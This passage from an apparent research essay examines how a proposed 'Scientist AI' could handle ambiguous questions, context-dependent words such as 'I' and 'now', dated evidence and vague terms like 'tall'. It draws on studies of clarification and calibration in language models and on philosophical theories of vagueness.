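where *q* is the answer to the original sentence, and *p*_A and *p*_B are the answers to the rewrites. This works only if the rewrites get different answers and the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another. Ambiguous sentences with known readings would test semantic coverage more directly than the paraphrase and translation checks that Bengio and colleagues propose.

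### Uncertainty about the reading and about the world

Suppose a model has learned that John and Anna both wear wedding rings but live at different addresses. It gives a probability of 0.95 that each has a spouse and 0.05 that they are married to each other. If both readings of "John and Anna are married" are equally likely, the answer is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

Equal weights are realistic here. Liu and colleagues asked nine people how this sentence relates to "John and Anna are not a couple". Four said the sentences contradict each other, and five said they don't.

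The model would also give 0.5 for a fair coin landing heads. Both answers are well calibrated. If many people asked questions like the one about John and Anna, and half of them intended each reading, about half of their claims would be true. But 0.5 is not the right probability for any of them, because each is asking about a claim whose probability is either 0.95 or 0.05.

Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, shows how the two cases differ. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, it is

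H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 each have an entropy of 0.29 bits. Learning which reading the asker means would therefore remove 0.71 bits of uncertainty. The remaining 0.29 bits are uncertainty about the world, as is the full 1 bit for the coin.

In general, write Y for the answer and R for the reading. Given the sentence, its context and the data,

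**H(Y) = I(Y; R) + Σᵣ P(*r*) H(Y | *r*)**

The sum is the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if we knew the reading. I(Y; R), the mutual information between the answer and the reading, is the average amount by which learning the reading would reduce our uncertainty about the answer.

This differs from the uncertainty about the reading, H(R), which is one bit in the example. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) points out that "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to the building with the highest tip or the one with the highest occupied floor, and that these could be the same building. The mutual information would then be zero, although the question is ambiguous.

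A model's lack of information can have the same effect. If it had learned nothing about John and Anna, it might give 0.5 on both readings, and the mutual information would again be zero. Learning about the rings and addresses would raise the mutual information to 0.71 bits without making the sentence more ambiguous. A question can also seem more ambiguous than it is if the model gives different answers to rewrites that mean the same thing. Nahum and colleagues therefore propose measuring H(R) directly.

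Mutual information shows whether clarification would change the answer the system can give now. H(R) matters more if the system is about to look for evidence or take follow-up questions, because it then needs to know what the user is asking about.

Researchers often call uncertainty about how to read a question "aleatoric", meaning irreducible, and uncertainty from missing knowledge "epistemic". These labels fit badly because the user can remove the first kind with one word of clarification. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) instead separates ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in how a model picks its words. The Scientist AI's Predictor returns a number, so it doesn't pick words at random, but averaging over samples from the Explainer adds some randomness.

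### Four ways to respond

A system that finds several readings can average over them, answer the likeliest one, list an answer for each, or ask the user which one they mean. The logarithmic score lets us compare these policies. It gives each answer a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes cost the most. This table gives the average penalty in bits for the question about John and Anna:

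| Policy | Readings equally likely | One reading 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the readings | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Answer the likeliest reading | 2.20 | 0.67 |
| List an answer for each reading | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Ask, then answer | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Averaging gives the lowest penalty of any single number, and it suits software that has to compare the answer with a threshold. But it doesn't show the user that adding one more word to the question would help.

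Answering the most likely reading works well when that reading is 90% likely, because most users get the answer they wanted. It works much worse when two readings are equally likely. If the probability is 0.95 under one reading and 0.05 under the other, half of the users would get the answer for the reading they didn't mean. Stating the assumed reading along with the answer would let them notice the mistake.

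Listing the answers does as well in the table as asking the user, because both let the user get the answer for the reading they intended. Both do better than averaging by exactly the mutual information, which is 0.71 bits when the readings are equally likely and 0.30 bits when one is 90% likely. The table leaves out their other drawbacks, and its figures hold only if the system has found the intended reading.

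Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, preferred listing to asking because it takes none of the user's time beyond reading the answers. But the list can become far too long. In one collection of parsed sentences that Liu and colleagues cite, 5% had at least 650,000 possible analyses when every choice of scope was counted separately. A useful list has to leave out nearly all of these, and it may leave out the one the user meant.

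*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) took the opposite approach and paired 5,653 ambiguous questions with clarifying questions. Clarifying questions make the user wait, and some don't help. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), researchers made AI agents ask ten questions before writing each database query. On average, 4.8 of the questions addressed a known ambiguity, 2.9 were about something that didn't matter, and the user couldn't answer 1.8 of them.

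The Scientist AI's Predictor cannot ask anything by itself, because it only returns a number and keeps no memory of earlier queries. An answer of "noprediction" wouldn't tell the user what was unclear either. The Scaffold, the code around the Predictor, would therefore have to handle clarification, for example like this:

1. The Explainer or an ordinary language model proposes unambiguous rewrites of the question.
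2. The Predictor estimates how likely the asker is to mean each rewrite, and how likely each rewrite is to be true.
3. The Scaffold calculates the mutual information.
4. If it is high enough to justify the delay, the Scaffold shows the user the rewrites and asks them to choose.
5. The Scaffold sends the chosen rewrite to the Predictor as a new query.

The design permits this because the Scaffold can call other tools. It can also show the user the statements the Explainer proposed, which would be one way to list the readings. But the calculation in step 3 is only useful if step 1 finds the right readings.

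### Finding the readings

Finding every reading is hard even for people. Min and colleagues had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. The workers also rewrote the question to fit each answer. For instance, a question about when Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy* has two answers, because they marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. More than half of the questions in the carefully checked parts of the dataset had several answers. In the training set, where only one worker looked at each question, 47% did, probably because people working alone missed some answers.

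Many of the ambiguities became apparent only after research. "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" seems clear until one learns that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. "Who won?" is obviously incomplete. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates these two kinds of question because they call for different responses. A system can offer the user a choice between the premiere and the cinema release, but for "Who won?" it can only ask for more detail.

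Liu and colleagues studied how ambiguity affects what follows from a sentence. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs of sentences, about a third of them ambiguous, with a rewrite for each reading. People disagreed strongly about how the ambiguous sentences related to each other, but mostly agreed once they saw the rewrites. Human judges accepted 32% of the rewrites GPT-4 wrote, compared with 90% of the dataset's own. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested two later models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on 62 ambiguous cases from AmbiEnt, and neither model detected the ambiguity in more than 21% of them.

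*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned the entropy formula into a practical method. A language model writes several clarified versions of a question, and the model under test answers each version repeatedly. Disagreement between answers to different versions gives an estimate of the mutual information, and disagreement between answers to the same version gives an estimate of the remaining uncertainty.

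The method was tested on 200 AmbigQA questions to see whether ambiguous questions got higher estimates of mutual information than clear ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing gives 50%. With GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the method's AUROC was 71.7%. Using the total uncertainty of GPT-3.5's answers instead gave only 54.9%, which supports splitting the uncertainty. With clarifications written by people, the method reached 89.8%, so much of the remaining error came from GPT-4 failing to find the right readings.

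Three years later, detection was still weak. Nahum and colleagues compared this approach with their own, which groups the clarifications by meaning and measures uncertainty over the groups without answering any of them. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B on three datasets. Their best version averaged 63.3% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for the best method that used answers. The gain was small, but on AmbigQA their method produced only 157 tokens per question, compared with 645 for Hou and colleagues' method.

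### Whether models ask

A model may recognize that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified more than half of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given the questions without being asked about ambiguity, they nearly always answered. Even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

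Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask for clarification even less often, although the passages could have revealed other readings of the question. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that human raters find helpful, so models learn not to mention their doubts. The models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

Newer models ask questions more often on long tasks, but how often varies widely between models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models workplace tasks with missing details and a tool for asking the user. Across 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. By then, a wrong guess about the task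 could already have wasted much of the work.

Instructions alone may not fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to seek clarification either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. Li and colleagues instead trained models with two rewards. The first is for asking about ambiguous queries and answering clear ones. The second depends on how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer. The second reward is closely related to mutual information, which equals the average of these gains when the reply reveals which reading the user meant and the probabilities are right.

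Another trained agent, in *CLEAT* (2026), asked about 85.6% of underspecified instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84.0% of all cases. The paper reports both figures because an agent that asked about everything would score 100% on the first. Some agents that asked equally often differed greatly in how well they judged when to ask.

Tang and colleagues argue that whether a model should ask for clarification depends on what it has learned. In their method, the model proposes answers to a question and writes a clarified version of the question for each. The method keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again when asked the clarified version. The model should abstain if no answers are left, give the answer if one is left, and ask for clarification if several are left.

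The tests included models up to GPT-5.5. Most earlier detection methods performed close to chance at telling whether the model itself could find several answers to a question. The new method did best overall, though simply asking the larger models to list all plausible answers also worked well. Even the strongest model could supply noticeably fewer of the valid answers than the human annotators found.

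This rule could violate semantic coverage. A model that has only learned about the 2016 *Jungle Book* would answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking which film was meant, which is correct under Tang and colleagues' rule. Someone who meant the 1967 film would get a confident answer about the wrong film. Semantic coverage would require the model to allow for other films even if it couldn't say who voiced the snake in them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out readings that a model can recognize but not answer.

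### Whether models stay calibrated

A system that never asks for clarification should at least be less confident when a question is unclear. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Don't You Know?* with 539 clear questions and a rewritten version of each that left out a crucial detail. They applied 16 ways of measuring confidence to five models, including GPT-4.1. A good measure should be high for correct answers to clear questions, and low both for wrong answers and for any definite answer to an unclear question.

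The researchers scored each measure by how well it picked out the responses to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The best measure on the clear questions scored 0.644, but fell to 0.427 when the unclear ones were added. All 16 measures got worse, and none scored above 0.453 on the mixture. One possible reason is that a model can interpret an unclear question the same way every time. Its answers then agree, and a measure based on agreement wrongly indicates that the model knows the answer.

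*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that knowing whether a question is ambiguous makes it easier to predict a model's errors from its uncertainty. However, the method needs training examples that people have labeled as ambiguous or clear.

These studies tested ordinary language models, whereas the Scientist AI would be trained to match the posterior directly, which already averages over readings. A trained network might still learn that average poorly. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) trained small models on artificial text with known true probabilities and found that their predictions were less accurate in contexts with more plausible next words. A Predictor chooses only between true and false, so it might avoid this difficulty, but it would still have to learn how often people intend each reading, and it may have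 little data for a sentence that few people have written.

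## Questions that depend on time, place and speaker

A clear sentence can make different claims on different occasions. "I am hungry" is about whoever is speaking, so it can be true when Ana says it and false when Ben does. Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, and the best-known account of them is David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989).

Kaplan separates two things that people call "meaning". The character of a sentence is the constant rule that every competent speaker knows, such as the rule that "I" refers to the speaker. The content is the claim that this rule produces on a particular occasion. Roughly,

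character(speaker, time, place) = content

content(state of the world) = true or false

"I am here now" shows why Kaplan needs both character and content. People are always wherever they are speaking, so the sentence is true whenever someone says it. But if Ana says it in Lisbon at noon on 5 March 2026, its content is that Ana is in Lisbon at that time. That could have been false, because she might have taken the train to Porto.

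"I am in Lisbon" can be true for Ana and false for Ben in the same possible world, so it can't specify a statement-variable, which has only one truth value in each world. The statement given to the model must therefore specify the person, place and time. Filling in these details can change the right probability. Ana can be certain of "I am here now" without any evidence, but someone who doesn't know her plans might give the filled-in version, "Ana is in Lisbon at noon on 5 March 2026", a probability of 0.3.

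People often read a text long after it was written, so words such as "now" do not always refer to the time of writing. The note "I am not here now" on an office door can be true, because "now" means the time when a visitor reads it.

### Tense, unstated limits and precision

Tense also works like an indexical. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". If Newton was telling the truth, the underlying fact is that he had an apple in 1666.

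Whenever a source asserts a claim, Requirement 4.6 makes the Explainer propose the claim itself. The Explainer has to propose the claim's content rather than copy the source's words. If it copied Newton's words, Newton would share the variable "I have an apple" with everyone else who has ever said so.

Part of what a sentence means may not correspond to any word in it. A host who says "everyone has left" after a party, while still there, means that all the guests have left. Philosophers call this narrowing of "everyone" domain restriction. A program that only looked for words like "I" and "now" would miss it.

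Context also sets how precise a claim has to be. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), David Lewis discusses "France is hexagonal", which is true enough for many purposes. If someone then insists that Italy isn't really boot-shaped, and the others accept this, the standards have risen and France no longer counts as hexagonal. Lewis observed that it is easier to raise the standards than to lower them.

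The precision required of a statement can greatly affect its probability. Suppose a model's forecast for the length of a train journey is a normal distribution with a mean of 123 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The probability that "the journey takes two hours" is about 0.99 if any time within 15 minutes of two hours counts, but about 0.13 if the time must be within one minute.

### Water in the refrigerator

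The writer David Chapman's *purpose of meaning*, on the website Meaningness, adapts an example from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and a friend says yes. The first person can't find it and asks where it is. The friend replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

The answer is useless to someone who wants a glass of water. But in a biochemistry lab, it could warn someone storing a chemical that traces of moisture would ruin. It could even help a thirsty person lost in the desert, who could squeeze the eggplant.

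One response is to split "water" into two meanings, the chemical and the drink. Chapman argues that this isn't enough, because what counts as a good answer depends on what the asker is trying to do. A friend who is asked whether there is any water might say yes because there is some weak lemonade and they guess that it will do. The philosopher Segal discusses a related example from Noam Chomsky, in which a purifier makes tap water chemically indistinguishable from a restaurant's tea. People would still call what comes out of the tap "water", so even a full chemical analysis doesn't settle which word applies.

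Chapman concludes that there is no general method for interpreting what people say. This challenges the formula that weighs readings, because the formula assumes a complete list of them. The Explainer could partly address this by proposing new readings for each query, such as "The refrigerator contains something the asker would be happy to drink", but it would need to know or guess why the person is asking.

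### Making a sentence stand alone

Rewriting a sentence so that it no longer depends on its context is called decontextualization. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) say that a correct rewrite must be interpretable without any context and have the same truth conditions as the original had in context.

In one example from Choi and colleagues, someone asks whether Croatia's football team has ever won the World Cup. The reply is that "their best result thus far" was to reach the final in 2018, which France won. The rewrite replaces "their" with the team's name and adds "in the FIFA World Cup". It need not preserve the implied answer to the question, which is no. It keeps "thus far" because Choi and colleagues deliberately left references to the time, place and speaker unchanged. A model that reads texts from different centuries has to replace "thus far" with a date.

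*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "They will update the policy next year", in which "they", "the policy" and "next year" are all unclear. The table places this sentence on an invented museum website and shows how to turn it into a statement that can be understood on its own.

| Step | Result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
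| Record the source and date | On 10 December 2024, the Porto City Museum's website stated: "They will update the policy next year." | The date may be when a program copied the page, perhaps in 2026. |
| Replace "they" | The museum's trustees will update the policy next year. | "They" may be the ticket agency. |
| Replace "the policy" | The museum's trustees will update its refund policy next year. | The page may also discuss a photography policy. |
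| Replace "next year" | The museum's trustees will update its refund policy in 2025. | The museum may count in financial years, and a copying date in 2026 would give 2027. |
| Add unstated limits | The museum's trustees will update its refund policy for individual visitors in 2025. | The policy may cover school groups too, and correcting a typing error may or may not count as an update. |
| Remove the tense | The museum's trustees update its refund policy for individual visitors at some time in 2025. | The statement no longer shows that this was a plan. |

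If each of the six steps were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the whole rewrite would be right about 74% of the time.

It is therefore safer to keep the original words in the record, as in the quotation from Newton. The Explainer can then propose several rewrites, and the Predictor can estimate how likely it is that the writer meant each one. A wrong rewrite does less damage if it can be checked against the original. But if the first step loses the date or the surrounding text, later steps may be unable to recover it.

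Choi and colleagues had two experts judge rewrites of 100 Wikipedia sentences. On average, the experts judged 67.5% of a language model's rewrites and 78.5% of human annotators' rewrites to be sufficient and correct. The researchers chose Wikipedia partly because its sentences are easier to rewrite than those in news or literature. Social media posts, which depend on complex social situations, are also hard to rewrite, so the error rate could be higher on much of the text that a world model would learn from.

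Metropolitansky and Larson later measured how missing context affects fact-checking. They used GPT-4o to extract claims from chatbot answers by four methods. For each claim that lacked some context, they wrote a version with as much context as possible, then searched the web for evidence about both. The missing context changed the verdict for 11.5% to 13.5% of all claims, depending on the method and the search engine.

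In one example, a podcast guest supports government regulation while discussing electric vehicles, but the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might reject that claim after finding that Smith opposes regulating health care. Checking only whether a claim follows from its source would miss this problem, because this one does. Claims from the researchers' own method, Claimify, followed from their sources 99% of the time. Claimify also discards a sentence if readers would probably disagree about what it means, which avoids some wrong guesses but loses the evidence in that sentence.

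### The asker's context

Questions need the same treatment as sources. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) gives the example "When was the last time states were created?" The answer is 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States.

Before sending a query Q(*y* | *x*) to the Predictor, the Scaffold should use the asker's location to rewrite a *y* such as "New states were last created here in 1996" as "New states were last created in Nigeria in 1996". Adding "The asker is in Nigeria" to the context *x* is not enough. In the formal model, *x* is a condition on the world and does not change which variable *y* names, so the version with "here" would still name a single variable for every asker. If the location is unknown, the Scaffold can ask the user or weigh the possible places.

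The date of the question needs similar care, because a model's data end before people start using the model. Suppose the data run to 1 January 2026 and show that Ana is mayor on that day. A user asks on 1 December 2026 whether Ana is mayor now. If mayors leave office at a steady rate, with a 20% chance of leaving in any year, and former mayors don't return, the probability that Ana is still mayor is 0.8^(11/12), or about 0.82. A model that treated "now" as the end of its data would give a probability close to 1.

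To make this adjustment, the model has to know how quickly an answer can change. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. Without examples to learn from, six open-weight models chose the exact class for 29% to 40% of the questions and came within one class for 60% to 76%. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers, because the reference labels came from another language model and matched human judgments 76% of the time in a sample.

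For 1,121 of the questions, how often the answer changes depends on the situation. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but stays the same between them.

### Keeping causes before effects

The Scientist AI also needs dates for its causal models. Bengio and colleagues do not allow a variable to have a cause with a later date. Suppose a bridge collapses in 2023, a court hears the resulting case in 2024, and an article describes the collapse in 2025. If the system uses the article's date for the collapse, the rule prevents the model from treating the collapse as the cause of the court case. Each record therefore needs the date of the event as well as the date of the report.

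The dates must also be precise enough to show which event came first. If a bridge collapses and the police close the road on the same day, and only the day is recorded, the rule allows either event to have caused the other.

Bengio and colleagues also divide variables into past and future. Past variables include everything that could have influenced the training data, and future variables include the answers the system releases. When the Predictor estimates what would happen if the system released an answer, only the probabilities of future variables may change.

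A published forecast that a bank will fail in 2030 might cause the failure by frightening customers into withdrawing their money, but it can't affect whether the bank failed in 2008. An undated variable named "The bank fails" would mix the two cases. If the system classed the variable as past, the model would omit the forecast's effect on customers, and if the system classed it as future, the model could show the forecast changing what happened in 2008.

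### How language models handle missing places and dates

Zhang and Choi estimated that about 16.5% of the questions in a widely used collection of Google searches depended on when or where someone asked them. When a question didn't give a location, their retrieval-based model was right 23.8% of the time if the intended place was the United States, 10.0% if it was India, and 2.9% if it was a rarely mentioned place. The model had apparently learned to default to the places people ask about most.

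Adding the location to the question raised the model's overall accuracy on these questions from 6.1% to 25.0%. Adding a date to time-sensitive questions helped only after the researchers trained the model on such questions. Even with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, the model was about 15 percentage points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since its training questions were collected. These models are now very old, but later work has found related problems.

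Recent models have a default date as well. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured it in two ways. They asked models for the current year and had them continue sentence openings such as "In 2030 there", using many different years. A model that treats the year as past should continue with "was" or "were", and otherwise with a word like "is" or "will". In 13 models trained only to predict text, the year at which the verbs changed differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years.

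van Adrichem and colleagues then told models that it was a different year. A small model trained with such instructions gave the new year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verbs matched the new year for only 1.7%. The best results came from Qwen3.5-27B, which always gave the right year and whose verbs matched it 53.3% of the time. The target years ran from 1900 to 2250, so many were far from any realistic use. Still, the result shows that a model can report the date it was given while other parts of its output assume a different one. A test of the Predictor should therefore check whether a new date changes its answers about events, as well as its answer about the date.

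Models can also fail to use current information they have. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) reports that, on a test called evolveQA, models often gave outdated answers when answering in their own words but picked the current answer when choosing from a list. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that an outdated passage in the prompt could override a model's newer knowledge.

Attaching dates to the evidence doesn't solve the problem if a model confuses what the dates refer to. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models with an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page. In one example, a hockey player belonged to the Columbus Blue Jackets in the older version and the Boston Bruins in the newer one. Each version had its revision date and the date a program collected it. The question was about a day after both revisions, so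 the newer version had the right answer.

The researchers then swapped only the collection dates, so that the older version's matched the day in the question and the newer version's was a day later. This shouldn't affect the answer, because copying an old page doesn't update it. Yet the accuracy of five open-weight models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy, for example, fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points when the researchers told the models to ignore collection dates.

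The effect was small for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on the Wikipedia pages, and letting Qwen3.5-35B reason before answering cut its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. More capable models may therefore largely avoid this mistake. But the Scientist AI would also train on its dates, so a wrong date could affect many later answers. Bengio and colleagues require a timestamp for each communication act, and if a pipeline filled in the collection date, old claims would look new.

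## Vague terms and the probability of a borderline case

Suppose a user asks a latent-truth world model whether a certain man is tall. The man's height is known to be 180 cm, and the model treats the cutoff for "tall" as equally likely to be anywhere from 175 to 185 cm. He is above half of those cutoffs, so the answer is 0.5. The model also gives 0.5 for a second man, who is equally likely to be 170 or 190 cm. Measuring the second man would settle the question, because he would turn out to be either below every cutoff or above them all, but measuring the first man again would leave the answer at 0.5.

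The first man is a borderline case, meaning that a vague word neither clearly applies to him nor clearly fails to, even when all the facts are known. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) explains that the difficulty is in applying the word to a particular case, not in choosing between meanings.

Asking the user what they meant helps less with a vague word than with an ambiguous one. *Vagueness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who says "child" can explain that they meant a young person rather than somebody's offspring, but can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. So a user who supplies a cutoff has replaced the original question with a more precise one.

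The Scientist AI's design has no special way to handle borderline cases. Its statement-variables can only be true or false, but "He is tall" may be neither if the man is 180 cm, so contextualization can't determine from the words alone whether the statement is valid. Removing every vague sentence would remove most of human language. Even Bengio and colleagues' example about rain in Montreal has borderline cases, such as a few drops of drizzle at the edge of the city.

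Labeling questions as vague too quickly would also be a mistake. A snake's tail begins where its ribs end, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even though the question of where it begins may seem to have no answer. A model that treated this question as vague would stop looking for evidence that could answer it.

### Where a spread of cutoffs could come from

The linguist Daniel Lassiter and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman proposed that listeners infer the cutoff for "tall" from the fact that a speaker chose to use the word. If the cutoff were very low, nearly everyone would be tall and the word would say little. If it were very high, the word would almost never be true. A listener who weighs these considerations against the heights of people in the relevant group will expect a cutoff somewhat above the average, but won't be sure exactly where. The probability that someone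 is tall therefore rises smoothly with their height:

P(tall | height *h*) = P(cutoff < *h*)

*Vagueness* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates such a curve using normally distributed cutoffs with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. This gives probabilities of 0.16 at 175 cm, 0.5 at 180 cm and 0.84 at 185 cm.

A latent-truth model could learn a similar curve from how people use the word. But most speakers have no exact cutoff in mind, so it's unclear what the model would be uncertain about. Philosophers have several answers, and these lead to different outputs for the man who is 180 cm.

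### An unknown boundary

Timothy Williamson holds that "tall" has an exact cutoff that nobody can know. This view, called epistemicism, suits the Scientist AI best because it makes "He is tall" always either true or false. If the AI gives that sentence a probability of 0.5, this is an ordinary probability that the man's height is above the cutoff.

The main argument for epistemicism comes from the sorites paradox. Its premises are that a man of 200 cm is tall, and that if a man is tall, so is a man 1 mm shorter. Applying the second premise 500 times implies that a man of 150 cm is tall. That is false, so the second premise must be false. By ordinary logic, there must then be some height at which a man is tall but a man 1 mm shorter is not.

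Williamson accepts this conclusion and explains why we can't find the cutoff. The cutoff depends on how huge numbers of people use the word, and the way it depends on their usage is as hard to predict as the weather far in advance, so someone who named the right height would be right only by luck.

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (Field, 2000), Hartry Field considers a moderately wealthy man, Joe. Even if we know all about Joe's income, assets and debts, epistemicists must say that there is still a hidden fact about whether he is rich. Field, who also denied that there is a hidden fact about what Newton meant by "mass", finds this view "beyond belief". He argues that epistemicists ignore the difference between facts we can't discover, such as some details of the inside of a black hole, and questions that have no factual answer.

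Epistemicism is also hard to apply in practice, because records of human usage could show a model where different people draw the cutoff but not where the real cutoff is. To turn usage into a probability for a borderline case, the model would have to assume a rule for how usage fixes the cutoff, and it could never test that rule.

### Truth on every acceptable cutoff

Kit Fine proposed in 1975 that a vague sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false under all of them, and neither otherwise. On this view, called supervaluationism, "He is tall" is neither true nor false of the man who is 180 cm. "Either he is tall or he isn't" is still true, because it is true whichever cutoff we choose.

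This suggests that the model should return a range of probabilities. For each acceptable cutoff, it could calculate the probability that the man's height is above that cutoff, then report the lowest and highest results. For the man who is 180 cm, the probability is 1 for cutoffs below 180 and 0 for cutoffs above 180, so the range is 0 to 1. For the man who is 170 or 190 cm, the probability is 0.5 for every cutoff from 175 to 185, so the range is just 0.5. Unlike a single probability, the range distinguishes the two men.

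But supervaluationists have to accept the sentence "There is a height at which a man is tall while a man 1 mm shorter is not", because it is true on every acceptable cutoff. This is awkward because they also deny that any particular height is the cutoff.

It is also unclear which cutoffs are acceptable. If they run from exactly 175 to exactly 185 cm, the model's answer is 1 for a man of 185.1 cm but "0 to 1" for a man of 184.9 cm. The theory then has two implausibly sharp boundaries instead of one. Field adds that it is hard to say what makes a cutoff acceptable without already relying on the idea of a borderline case.

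By 2020 Fine had changed his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that a case can be borderline only relative to a range of other cases, not in itself. On this view, a model would need a series of men of different heights before it could call any one of them borderline.

### Degrees of truth

Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees, so "He is tall" might be half true. Nicholas J. J. Smith combines this with ordinary uncertainty by saying that a person's degree of belief should equal the degree of truth they expect:

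**belief in *s* = Σ_w P(*w*) × degree of truth of *s* in *w***

Here *w* ranges over the ways the world could be. Suppose the degree to which a man is tall rises evenly from 0 at 175 cm to 1 at 185 cm. It is then 0.5 at 180 cm and 0.8 at 183 cm. If a man is equally likely to be either height, the belief that he is tall should be

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65

Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, objects that Smith's rule leaves no room for differences in judgment, because it gives everyone who knows a man's exact height the same degree of belief that he is tall. If Bob and Cam both know the height but Bob applies the word "tall" more readily, it seems natural to say that Bob believes more strongly that the man is tall. The objection matters less for a model meant to report the facts than for a theory of human psychology, at least if there are facts about degrees of truth.

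A second objection from Keefe applies directly to a model. Smith's rule gives 0.5 for both of the original men, but people may have good reason to act differently in the two cases. In an example that Keefe adapts from Dorothy Edgington, someone who wants coffee might gladly accept a cup that had a 50% chance of being coffee, but may not want a drink on the borderline between coffee and tea at all.

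Smith also says that nobody should bet on a borderline claim in the ordinary way, because the bet would never be settled. Calibration tests have the same problem. Testers check whether claims to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 are true about half the time, but they can't record whether the man who is 180 cm is tall.

Degree theories also need rules for combining claims. A common rule gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees. For example, a man of 180 cm might be tall to degree 0.5 and a man of 182 cm to degree 0.7, so "The taller man isn't tall" has a degree of 0.3. The rule then gives "The shorter man is tall and the taller man isn't" a degree of 0.3 as well, although no cutoff height for "tall" could make it true.

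Edgington avoids this by using "verities", or degrees of closeness to clear truth, that follow the rules of probability. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if we decided to count A as true. If we count the shorter man as tall, we must count the taller one as tall too, so "the shorter man is tall and the taller one is not" gets 0. Decock and Douven (2017) argue that verities could follow these rules because of how our concepts relate to one another.

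Edgington's account also explains why the steps of the sorites seem convincing. Suppose the verity of "tall" falls evenly from 1 at 185 cm to 0 at 175 cm. If two men differ in height by 1 mm, the claim that only the taller one is tall has a verity of at most 0.01. Each step therefore seems nearly certain, but over 100 steps the small losses of verity can add up to 1.

However, the general premise that anyone 1 mm shorter than a tall man is also tall gets a verity of 0. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, argues that this is a serious problem, because people find the general premise as convincing as the individual steps. They accept the steps because they think 1 mm is too little to matter, and that reason supports the general premise directly.

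The Predictor could easily use verities, since its outputs are already meant to follow the rules of probability. But a user who received 0.5 couldn't tell whether it was a verity or an ordinary probability.

### Belief that breaks the rules of probability

Stephen Schiffer argues that we have two kinds of partial belief, one for uncertainty and one for vagueness. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, illustrates this with two coins. If both are fair, the probability that the first lands heads and the second lands tails is 0.25. Suppose instead that the first coin is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, and that we half-believe each claim. It seems reasonable to also half-believe the combined claim that the first is shiny and the second is old. If we treated the two claims as independent and uncertain, the combined claim would get only 0.25, and a combination of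 ten such claims would get less than 0.001.

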